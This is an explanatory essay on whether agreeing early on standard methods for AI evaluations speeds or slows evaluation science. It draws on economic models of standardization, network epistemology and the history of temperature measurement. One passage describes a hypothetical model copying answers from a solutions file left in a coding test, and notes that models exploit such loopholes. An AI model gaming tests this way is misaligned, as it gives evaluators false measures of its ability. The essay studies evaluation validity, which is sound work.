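# Does early standardization of AI evaluations speed or stunt evaluation science?

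## What would be standardized, and the two opposing arguments

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or risks. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release. Companies run them before they buy, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Evaluators have mostly chosen their own methods, and the results are often hard to compare.

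Official bodies have begun to change this. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on one common kind of evaluation. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers still dispute whether many existing tests measure what their users think they measure.

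Early standardization means agreeing on a common method before there is good evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Some people expect this to speed up the science of evaluation, but there are reasons to fear that it will keep the science at an immature stage.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A model's programming ability is a construct, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly and that a test is meant to measure. Testing it requires choosing tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It contains 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and one report, and has to change the code to fix the bug. Automated tests then check the repair.

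Anyone running the test must decide how many of the 500 tasks to use, how to word the prompt, which tools to allow, how many attempts to count and how to score them. These decisions and the tasks make up the protocol. Protocols differ a good deal. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. It tested Claude 4 on all 500, without the planning tool. OpenAI reported its models' results on a subset of 477.

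Software called the harness feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools and records its answers. Evaluators also work on elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. They may reword an instruction that the model misreads or let it reason for longer before it answers.

An evaluation ends in a score, which for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 80%. Chen writes in *State of Benchmarks* that such a score covers only the ability to fix well-specified bugs in mature Python projects that already have good automated tests. Leaderboards report it as "coding ability", and readers infer a broader skill than was tested. The score can also understate a model's ability, since Chen finds Opus 4.5 a much better programmer in use than 80% would suggest.

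### Validity, reliability, reproducibility, comparability

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test's score as a measure of the construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) illustrates this with a model that answers 15 of 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems correctly, an accuracy of 75%. This score gives some support to the claim that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because olympiad problems often call on similar techniques. It gives much less support to the claim that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems reveal little about. Validity therefore belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, and a test that cannot support an ambitious claim may still support a modest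 one.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result, whether or not the result means what people claim. It is hard to achieve with language models. NAAIMES warns that a model's outputs will still vary after evaluators turn its deliberate randomness down to zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests. Reproducibility means that a second team gets the same result by following the stated method.

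Scores are comparable across systems, teams or dates when the conditions that matter were the same. A score on 489 tasks is not quite comparable to a score on 477. It is not always obvious which conditions matter. NAAIMES holds that evaluators should always score answers the same way for every model, but may have to vary the prompts and settings that produce the answers. A prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse, so an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best will learn little from using the same prompt for both.

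A test can be reliable, reproducible and comparable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose a coding test has 100 tasks, and its designers accidentally leave a file with the solutions in the folder where the model works. The model finds the file and copies from it. Five laboratories run the test with the same harness and protocol, and each reports a score of 94. The test is reliable, any competent team can reproduce the result, and the five scores are comparable. But the scores are worthless as a measure of programming ability, because the test measured whether the model could find a file. NAAIMES lists leftover solution files among the loopholes that models exploit.

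The gap is usually less crude. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, worked with NIST's AI centre to build DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much help a novice can get from a model. Accuracy on expert-written questions is some evidence of that, but a novice may not know what to ask, or may be unable to carry out a correct answer. The network's guidance treats studies of human "uplift", the help that a model adds to what a person could do anyway, as a separate kind of evaluation. In November 2026 NIST opened a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices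 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence).

### What a standard can fix, and how it can bind

People who argue about "standardizing evaluations" may mean quite different things. At least six layers could be standardized, and the coding example shows how much they differ.

| Layer | What agreement fixes | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of terms | Whether "solved" means solved at the first attempt |
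| Reporting format | The facts that accompany a score | Number of tasks, tools and attempts |
| Shared software | The harness | One program that runs every model |
| Protocol | The procedure | All 500 tasks, the same tools, five attempts averaged |
| Test items | The tasks themselves | The same bug reports for everyone |
| Pass marks | The score that has consequences | A buyer rejects any model below 70% |

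Even the vocabulary is unsettled. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation". On reporting, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that published recommendations focus much more on what evaluators disclose about a test than on how they run it. That emphasis would make sense if the field's main fault were failing to disclose its methods. A common reporting format would help correct that fault, but it would do little to improve a bad test that a laboratory discloses in full.

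Two existing shared software packages, Inspect and Moonshot, query models and record results, and both come with many public benchmarks installed. A team that adopts either package therefore finds some tests much easier to run than others, so agreement on a tool can gradually become agreement on test items without anyone having decided on them.

A voluntary NIST programme aims to establish common test items, and scores submitted models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for each organization to build its own assessment. This draft would standardize how tests are made while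 leaving their content to each organization.

Pass marks need the most justification, because they attach a decision to a number. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that developers use some benchmarks to steer improvement, deployers want to know whether a system fits a particular job, and regulators have other purposes. A threshold that makes sense for one of these users may be arbitrary for another.

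Standards also differ in how tightly they bind. Habit is formally the loosest kind, though it can be strong in practice. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists the habitual adoption of metrics with known weaknesses among the field's problems, and this can happen without a standards body. Voluntary guidance, such as the NIST draft of January 2026 and the network's document, involves more deliberate agreement. A funder or buyer can go further by making a method a condition of a grant or contract, and NIST already expects its practices to inform procurement.

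The most binding standards come from law. Salaudeen and colleagues note that under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk and so carry heavier duties. The Act then requires the providers of those models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For biosecurity, the Act requires a standard before scientists have agreed on one. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences, quotes the requirement and observes that no biosecurity evaluation currently has consensus support.

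Whether early standardization speeds or stunts evaluation science may well depend on the layer being standardized. A reporting format can be useful while validity is still in dispute, because critics need to know what a team did before they can say what was wrong with it. A legal pass mark, however, presupposes agreement on what the score means. The layers also depend on one another. In mapping the literature, *Evaluation Cards* notes that a better metric may bring little improvement if the test's purpose or the interpretation of its result remains vague.

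### The case for agreeing early

The argument in favour runs as follows.

1. When teams use common methods, others can reproduce their results and compare them across models, laboratories and dates.
2. Common methods spread the cost of infrastructure: a few groups build and maintain the tools, and everyone else can spend the time on research.
3. Reproducible and comparable results expose weak work, because a result that fails to reappear invites inspection.
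4. A field that finds its errors sooner and duplicates less work learns faster.
5. Therefore agreement on common methods speeds evaluation science, even if the methods are imperfect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, gives a short version of this argument in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI expects agreement between expert institutes to make evaluations more comparable "and so strengthen the science of evaluations". This inference relies on premises 3 and 4, which AISI does not argue for separately.

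*We need a Science of Evals*, published in 2024 by Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models for safety risks, states the complaint behind this view more fully. It calls current practice "much more an art than a science" and cites research in which small changes to a prompt's formatting changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also describes how Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model, using a new technique for producing answers, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. When both models instead gave 32 answers to each question and took the majority vote, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, Microsoft narrowly took the record with another prompting technique. Readers can learn very little from published scores if the ranking of two models depends on the protocol and each company picks its own.

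Apollo described three stages in a field's development, with aviation as the model. In a nascent field, researchers explore procedures and define basic terms. As the field matures, the parties reach informal agreement on norms. Only a mature field has formal standards with statistical backing, and Apollo called such a field "ready for law". It regarded evaluations of dangerous capabilities as still very young and did not conclude that the field should write formal standards at once. The essay therefore supports early agreement on terms, but also lends some support to the other camp's case against setting pass marks early. Apollo also raised the questions of validity ("Are we measuring the right quantity?") and whether results are trustworthy, and a common protocol helps mainly with the second.

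The complaint was still current in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published that January, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In October, *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) argued that evaluations of every kind, from automated benchmarks to attacks by human testers, often fail to define what they are testing before they begin. Some will take the problem's persistence after two years of voluntary effort as a reason for firmer agreement.

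One difficulty with premise 3 is that disagreement between laboratories exposes only the errors they do not share. In the invented case above, all five shared the error, so their agreement would have made the score of 94 look more reliable. A defender can reply that common practice includes shared record-keeping. If every laboratory keeps full logs of what the model did, as NAAIMES recommends, an outsider can read them and find the copied file. This is a fair reply about loopholes, but it helps less when the model solves the tasks without using a loophole and the tasks are a poor sample of the construct, because nothing in the logs will look wrong.

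### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the state of the science.

1. Researchers have not settled whether many AI evaluations measure their intended constructs.
2. Once a field agrees on a method, effort and money flow towards that method and away from its rivals.
3. An agreed method is costly to change: old scores lose their comparability with new ones, and people must rewrite the software, contracts and laws that refer to it.
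4. So the field goes on using an immature method although a better one is known or could be found. The name for this is lock-in.
5. Therefore agreement before there is good evidence of validity slows evaluation science.

Premise 1 has the strongest support. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that the concepts being measured are abstract and often contested, much like "democracy" or "ideology" in political science. In their example, an evaluator wants to know how much text in a model's output demeans social groups. She has to choose which groups to consider, define "demeaning", and pick observable signs of it, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal. She then has to decide whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers should count these signs, write instructions for them,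 and add up the counts. A reasonable colleague could choose differently at every step and get a different number, and there is no universally agreed set of correct answers against which to check either result. A standard adopted today would fix one such set of choices. Doubts about measurement extend well beyond demeaning text. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and judged very few of them rigorous.

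Premise 2 is familiar from schools, where teachers may teach to the test when their pupils face a fixed exam. Salaudeen and colleagues expect the same of developers who allocate resources by a benchmark that misses the capability they care about. More training then raises the score without improving the capability. NAAIMES concedes, in its guidance on automated evaluation, that automating also pushes evaluators towards constructs that a machine can easily score and away from the ones of real interest. If the agreed method is automated, research on everything that needs human judgement may be underfunded.

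The AI systems being evaluated are also changing. In April 2026, Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* reported on a meeting of experts who wanted standardized and reproducible methods for evaluating AI agents, systems that act on their own over long periods. It described many existing practices as ill-suited to agents. Supporters of early standardization can point out that the lack of a common method is an obstacle, while opponents can point out that a common method drawn up a few years earlier would probably have suited chatbots rather than agents.

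Few of the researchers who doubt validity oppose standards as such. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), which Wallach and several of her co-authors also co-wrote, proposes stating every measurement task in the same form, as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. One might measure the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in a search assistant's answers (instances) during ordinary use in the United States (population). If one team samples ordinary conversations and another samples deliberate attempts to provoke the system, stating both tasks in this form shows why their figures differ. The template does not prescribe test items or a pass mark, and its designers say that it offers no guidance on how to carry out the measurement. The argument above hardly applies to this kind of early standardization.

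### The cost of revision

Both arguments depend on what happens after the field adopts a standard. Supporters of early agreement accept that the first methods will be imperfect, so their case requires that the field be able to correct them. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, uses the term "epistemic iteration" for this process at its best, in which people adopt an imperfect standard, learn with its help, and use what they have learned to correct it. Opponents argue from premise 3 that the correction won't come in time. If a flawed standard is easy to revise, the field gets a few years of flawed scores, and what it learns may make up for them. But the field needs to be nearly right when it agrees if revision is hard.

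Some drafters of guidance have planned for revision from the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that compare randomly assigned groups of people, for instance with and without an AI system. It offers its rules as a starting point, "not a finalized standard", and suggests that institutions turn some of them into formal requirements as the field matures. Its precedent is the TOP Guidelines, which are rules on openness in research. A committee proposed them in 2015, thousands of journals and organizations adopted them, and a substantially updated version followed in 2025. This history is evidence that a widely adopted standard can change, although the update took ten years. The TOP Guidelines also govern what researchers disclose, so revising them did not make any scores harder to compare over time.

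Changing the test items breaks such a series unless someone pays for a linking study, which runs the old and new versions of the test on the same systems so that scores can be converted. Changing the protocol may also require a linking study, and only a legislature or regulator can change a pass mark set in law. The two arguments therefore differ on how much these revisions cost and who pays for them.

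## Formal models of when to agree on one method

Economists have studied a similar choice in telephones, video recorders and computer networks, where buyers gain from using the same technology as everyone else but may all settle on a poor one. Philosophers of science have studied it in research communities. Both groups' models concern products or hypotheses, so they cannot settle what evaluators should do, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

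### Agreeing before or after a trial

Choi's *Standardization and Experimentation* (1994) presents the model closest to the question. It has two users, two incompatible technologies and two periods. Neither user knows how good either technology is, and they can find out only through use. In any period when both users have the same technology, each gets an extra benefit from compatibility. A user who changes technology after the first period pays a switching cost, such as the cost of retraining.

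The two users meet at the start, before either has a stake in one technology. They can standardize immediately, which gives them compatibility in both periods, but they must choose without knowing what either technology is worth, and they never learn the value of the one they reject. Alternatively, they can each adopt a different technology and go without compatibility for the first period. Both values then become public, and the user with the worse technology can switch to the better one.

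That last move may not happen. Suppose the better technology is worth 10 to each user in the second period, the worse one 6, and compatibility 3. The user with the worse technology would gain 4 in quality and 3 in compatibility by switching, so she switches if it costs her less than 7. Her switch would also give the other user 3, so switching benefits the two of them together at any cost below 10, but she has no reason to count the other user's gain. If switching costs 8, she doesn't switch, and they are jointly worse off. If switching costs very little and the technologies are close in quality, each user would rather switch than stay incompatible, and the one with the worse technology may wait for the other to switch.

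Users who foresee this expect less from a trial than it could give them, so they sometimes standardize in advance when a trial followed by a sensible switch would have served them better. Choi's claim that users standardize in advance too often refers only to these cases. In his model, early agreement is still the right choice in many cases, and where it is wrong, it is because the users can't agree later. He also assumes that they can't pay each other. In the example above, a payment of 2 from the other user would be enough to make the switch happen, and a research funder could do the same by paying laboratories to convert.

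Trying both technologies before agreeing on one is worth more when they may differ a lot, and less when compatibility is valuable or switching is expensive. It is also worth more when their quality is less closely correlated. Two multiple-choice exams probably share most of their weaknesses, so evaluators would learn less by trying both than by trying one exam alongside a study of people using the model at work.

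Choi also warns that once everyone has standardized, nobody can know how the untried technology would have performed, which may be one reason standards have a reputation for success. A trial that finds two technologies equally good looks like a waste in hindsight, even if running it was a sensible decision at the time.

### The incentive to improve

The technologies in that model have fixed values that users discover. *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) instead models technologies that firms can improve. Its example is second-generation mobile telephony. The European Union required every operator to use one standard, GSM, while the United States let operators choose and at one point had four technologies with nearly national coverage. Cabral and Salant asked whether a single standard might have slowed research, although many people regard the European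 policy as the success.

In one model, two firms begin at the same technical level. In each period they decide whether to share a standard, and then each decides how much to spend on research that may raise its technology to the next level. Doubling the chance of success quadruples the cost. If they share a standard, any improvement belongs to both. A firm then gains nothing from its own success if its rival also succeeds, and only an equal share if its rival fails, so each is tempted to leave the research to the other. If they keep separate standards, a firm that gets ahead can bargain for more than half of the joint profit when the two agree on a standard later, and a firm that keeps up avoids accepting less than half. Both therefore spend more on research than they would under a shared standard.

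The firms do best to keep separate standards until one of them succeeds, and then standardize, when both the profit they lose through incompatibility in the meantime and the difference in profit between a leader and a laggard are small. For separate standards to be best for society as well, incompatibility must also do little harm to consumers. The result also assumes that an agreement is permanent and that both firms own every later improvement.

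In Choi's model, users choose to agree on a standard too soon because they can't bargain well later. But in Cabral and Salant's model, firms bargain without friction and keep separate standards when that benefits them, and a regulator causes harm by imposing a single standard.

The free-riding argument applies only partly to evaluation. Academic researchers publish improvements to tests, and get credit for them, with or without a standard, so the standard does not cause the sharing. A company that sells tests is more like the firms in the model, because it earns little by building a better test if every buyer has to use the common one. Maintaining a shared test has the same problem, since no one in particular has a reason to make corrections that benefit everyone.

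Ortt and Egyedi offer some evidence to compare with the theory in *Do Pre-existing Standards and Regulations Hamper or Stimulate the Development and Diffusion*, which examines fifty radically new high-tech products from 1850 onward. Where an industry already had standards and regulations that a new product could build on, the product took less time to get from its first sale to large-scale production. They found no such effect on the time from invention to first sale. The results mildly favor early standards, but these were general standards that existed before the product, and a standard for the product itself might work differently.

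### Lock-in, and whether it happens

Many methods become common without any formal agreement. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. For example, *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. In Arthur's model, chance events give one technology an early lead, which attracts more adopters. The market can then lock in to a technology that is not the best available, even if every adopter chose sensibly. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to undo the result.

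The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in 1985, when he described how the QWERTY keyboard survived. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. People often tell a similar story about videotape. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur developed his theory, presents VHS as having beaten a technologically better rival, Beta. In AI research, the translation score BLEU may be another example.

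The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted these stories. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the trials favouring the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's supposed superior, were badly controlled, and that August Dvorak was involved in some of them. VHS cassettes recorded for longer, which mattered to many videotape buyers. They also objected more generally that a model can show only that inefficient lock-in is possible. To show that it has happened, one has to identify a better alternative that people could have known about at the time, and show that switching would have been worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis held that few if any of the famous cases meet this standard.

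Critics of AI benchmarks should take this seriously, because it is easier to find a benchmark with known faults that people still use than to name its replacement and show that the gain would justify switching. In the videotape case, which format was better depended on what the buyer wanted, just as the validity of a test depends on the claim someone wants to support with its score.

The objection is weaker for tests than for keyboards, however. Liebowitz and Margolis expect people to escape a bad standard because someone can profit by offering a better one, but a better test may not earn its inventor a profit. And if everybody uses the standard test, nobody collects the evidence that would show that a rival is better. If lock-in has happened, it is therefore part of the reason there are few proven cases of it.

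### When a community shares its results too readily

Philosophers have found that a community can abandon the better option even without switching costs. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. Their initial estimates of the chance that it is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try the new treatment, and the two pessimists stay with the old one, whose success rate everybody knows. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials come out slightly against it.

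All four hear both results. Their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46%, so all of them now prefer the old treatment. Nobody tries the new one again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%. She would have run another trial and might have found that the new treatment is better. In this example, the chance of two misleading results is 16%.

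Zollman then simulated some groups in which researchers were arranged in a ring and heard only from their two neighbours, and others in which everyone heard from everyone. The fully connected groups decided much faster but settled on the worse option more often, because a run of misleading results reached all the members at once.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats Zollman's simulations over a wider range of conditions. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%. Large groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better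 option 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring found it 100% of the time but took 1,977.

So the effect appears when learning is hard because there are few researchers, small batches of data and options of nearly equal quality. In a later review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that the value of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is. He also reports laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes searched better when their members had less information about one another. Diversity can also go too far. In Zollman (2009), *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, researchers with both limited information and extreme initial beliefs never came to agree.

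Research on the validity of AI evaluations may well fall in the difficult region, since good evidence is scarce and rival methods can look about equally plausible. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities match which settings of these models. They also see better remedies than withholding results from people. Researchers can be stubborn or curious enough to keep testing an option that looks unpromising, or a field can demand more data before it counts a question as settled. The second remedy is itself a standard of evidence, and it would delay premature agreement on method.

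Laboratories can also share all their results while using different methods. The harm in Zollman's model comes when everybody stops trying one of the options, and a binding standard can cause this directly, whatever people believe. The reassuring results for large communities do not apply in that case, because a thousand laboratories that all use method A produce no data on method B.

### A ten-year example

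A simple example with arbitrary numbers combines the main considerations. Suppose a field has ten years to use two test methods, each equally likely to be the better one. The better method yields 10 units of useful knowledge a year, and the other yields 6. If all teams use the same method, the field gains another 3 units a year because teams can compare scores and share tools.

If the field commits permanently to one method, it gets an average of 8 a year, plus 3 a year for common use, for a total of 110 over the decade.

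If instead half the field uses each method for T years, it gets 8 a year without the bonus. Everybody then adopts the better method and gets 13 a year. The total over ten years is 8T + 13(10 − T), or 130 − 5T. A two-year trial yields 120. A four-year trial yields 110, the same as fixing a method on the first day, so a trial is worthwhile here only if it lasts less than four years.

The field can also adopt one method provisionally and go on comparing it with the other for two years. It then gets 11 a year for two years and 13 a year for eight, for a total of 126. Half the time it will have started with the wrong method and will lose some output, S, by switching, so the average is 126 − S/2. This beats the two-year wait if S is below 12, a little less than one year's output from the better method in common use. The loss from switching varies greatly in practice between kinds of test.

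The provisional standard does best because the field has the benefits of agreement while it learns. If comparison stops once the standard is in place, the field never discovers which method is better, the provisional standard becomes permanent, and the yield drops back to 110. Even if switching doesn't reduce the yield, the provisional standard beats waiting only when the chance that somebody carries out the comparison is above 62.5%. If switching reduces the yield by 6, the chance must be above 77%.

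### Which assumptions carry over to test methods

The example and most of the models assume that people learn how good an option is by using it, as doctors do when they see whether patients recover. An evaluator who runs a test sees only a score. After two years she will know what the test costs and how much its results vary from run to run, but she may still not know whether it measures the right thing. Finding that out takes evidence from outside the test, such as whether a model with high marks in chemistry helps novices. Without such studies, a trial period could leave the field no better able to choose between methods. In the example, a two-year trial beats fixing a method at once only if the field then picks the better method at least 69% of the time.

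The benefit of common use is also different for evaluations. Two people with the same poor telephone system can still talk to each other, and in Choi's model compatibility is worth the same whichever technology the users share. Comparable scores from an invalid test may be worth nothing, as with the leftover solutions file. If common use adds 3 to the better method and nothing to the worse, choosing one immediately yields only 95, and waiting up to seven years yields more.

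Other differences favour agreeing early. AI systems change, so a method for testing them may not stay useful for ten years. If it lasts five, a two-year trial does only as well as fixing a method at once. Choi's users must each choose one technology per period, but evaluators can run two tests on the same model in the same week, so they can study a rival method without giving up the common one. Choi also leaves out converters, devices that let users of one technology enjoy the benefits of another. A linking study does something similar for tests.

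The table shows how the yields change with each assumption. S is again the cost of switching.

| Assumption | Fix one at once | Try both for two years | Provisional standard, compared for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 110 | 120 | 126 − S/2 |
| The field identifies the better method only 60% of the time | 110 | 107 | 113 − S/2 |
| Common use adds nothing to the worse method | 95 | 120 | 123 − S/2 |
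| Methods stay useful for five years | 55 | 55 | 61 − S/2 |
| Comparison stops when the field adopts a standard | 110 | 120 | 110 |

When switching is easy, the provisional standard does best in every row except the last. These sums leave out the cost of comparing the methods. Zollman describes exploration as a public good: whoever tries the less promising option bears the loss, and the whole group benefits from what they learn. A laboratory that has already built its work around the standard has even less reason to spend money on the rival method. A body that issues a provisional standard would therefore need to fund the comparison or require its members to do it.

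## The history of physical measurement: temperature and electrical resistance

Provisional standards have a good record in physics. In 1927 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which sets international units, provisionally adopted a temperature scale, and measurement scientists have since replaced it three times. In the 1860s a committee of British scientists issued a standard of electrical resistance that was more than 1% off, and later congresses corrected it. People who want AI evaluators to agree early can cite both cases, but how much early agreement helped depended on what the scientists agreed on.

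### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Early instrument makers chose their own reference points for marking thermometers. One Florentine thermometer used snow and the hottest day in Florence. Others used melting butter or the temperature of a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory (Machin, 2024, *Evolution of temperature measurement*). A 1754 thermometer in Utrecht has 18 scales so that its owner could convert between them, and *The emergence of temperature scales* (Machin, 2026) shows a table from about 1789 with 28. By the early nineteenth century only three scales were in wide use, although scientists had made no concerted effort to reduce the number.

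Common reference points did not make thermometers agree in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives readings for three liquids that all show 0 °C in freezing water and 100 °C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer shows 50, the alcohol one shows 44 and the water one 26. At most one of them can be right, and Chang explains why it was so hard to find out which:

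1. A scientist wants to measure temperature, which nobody can observe directly.
2. She therefore observes something else, such as the height of a column of mercury, and infers the temperature from it.
3. The inference needs a law that relates the height to the temperature.
4. To test that law she would have to know both the height and the temperature, but she has no way to know the temperature until she has a thermometer she can trust.

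An evaluator who wonders whether a test score tracks a model's ability is in much the same position.

Jean-André De Luc tried to break the circle in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water was of little use for finding true temperatures until somebody settled whether this was so. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air thermometers instead, but he relied on a theory that heat is a material substance, which physicists later abandoned.

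In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. When his air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer with a crystal bulb showed 360.5 °C and one of ordinary glass showed 354 °C. Air thermometers with different air densities stayed within 0.3 °C of one another up to about 340 °C. Regnault rejected mercury for temperatures above 100 °C and used air.

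He needed no theory of heat to do this, only the assumption that a body has a single temperature at any moment, so two instruments that disagree cannot both be right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) calls this kind of agreement a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity.

Checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed could reveal that a type was unreliable, but not that its readings were correct. Regnault never showed that air expands evenly as it warms. He was also lucky to get a clear result, because several types might each have passed the test while disagreeing with one another. For instance, a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas differed from one filled with air by almost 3 °C near 320 °C.

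The same weakness affected the measurement of very high temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood judged the heat of a kiln by how much a piece of clay shrank in it. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU, Chang considers these methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's, with their agreement with each other as their main strength. That agreement was still better evidence than five laboratories getting the same score from the same faulty coding test, because the critics' methods worked in different ways and were less likely to share an error.

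### How theory corrected the thermometer

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked alongside Regnault in Paris in 1845. Over the following decade he developed a definition of temperature based on an ideal heat engine, so it did not depend on the behaviour of mercury, air or any other substance. To find out how far real thermometers departed from this definition, he and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the small change in temperature on the other side. An ideal gas would have shown no change, so the size of the change indicated how much a gas thermometer needed correcting. The correction for air was slight. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits these experiments with establishing that Regnault's instruments agreed in practice with Thomson's scale.

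Joule and Thomson measured the change with ordinary mercury thermometers, whose errors hardly mattered because the correction was so small. They used an imperfect standard to improve that standard, which Chang calls epistemic iteration. No one had a final proof at any stage. Mapping Ignorance adds that scientists had to judge when the instruments agreed well enough for further work.

### The international temperature scale

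Thomson's definition was of little use in a factory, because gas thermometers are slow and awkward. Even now, according to Machin, one of the best instruments of this kind can take a week to measure a single temperature. The 1927 scale was a procedure that any well-equipped laboratory could follow. It assigned temperatures to reproducible events, such as the boiling of sulphur (444.60 °C) and the melting of gold (1063 °C), and it prescribed three instruments, with formulas for the temperatures in between. The Conference adopted the 1927 scale pending better data, according to Fellmuth (2018) in *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90*, which covers the scale now in force.

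Among other odd faults, the temperature scale gave aluminium no official freezing temperature. It specified one instrument for temperatures up to 660 °C and another above that, and aluminium freezes almost exactly at the changeover. The freezing point was slightly above 660 °C when measured with the first instrument and slightly below it when measured with the second, so both readings fell outside the range assigned to the instrument.

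The official temperature of the gold point, where gold melts or freezes, shows how far a stated value moved.

| Scale | Gold point | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1063 °C | Replaced differing national scales |
| 1948 | 1063 °C | Changed values only above 630 °C, by less than the uncertainty of most measurements |
| 1968 | 1064.43 °C | Changed values enough for many users to notice |
| 1990 | 1064.18 °C | Changed values again, mostly bringing them closer to Thomson's definition |

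Rusby (2026), in *The Run-up to the ITS-90*, says physicists now think the 1990 value is about 0.05 °C too low, but each change has been smaller than the one before. The values assigned to ordinary temperatures changed far less. A reading of 100 °C on the 1968 scale became 99.974 °C on the 1990 scale, and news reports at the time announced that water did not boil at 100 °C.

Older results could still be used because metrologists published formulas for converting them, much as linking studies provide conversions between tests. The first conversion from the 1968 scale to the 1990 scale was wrong for part of the range. It gave a difference between the scales of about 0.4 °C near 780 °C. Later measurements reduced this to about 0.1 °C, and metrologists issued a revised conversion in 1994. The instrument prescribed by the 1968 scale for those temperatures could repeat a reading only to within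 0.1 or 0.2 °C, which limited the precision of any conversion. Linking an old AI benchmark to a new one has the same limit, since old scores that vary from run to run cannot give a precise conversion.

Rusby, who helped draft the 1990 temperature scale, recalls that its start date came from the drafters' parent committee, which wanted it to begin on 1 January 1990, together with new electrical constants. Two major gas-thermometer experiments disagreed by about 0.03 °C near 457 °C, so the drafters chose a value between them. Better results from acoustic thermometers came just too late to be used. The drafters also voted 10 to 2 to include one part of the scale that missed their own accuracy target. Rusby thought at the time that the scale would last for ever, but he now favours revising it.

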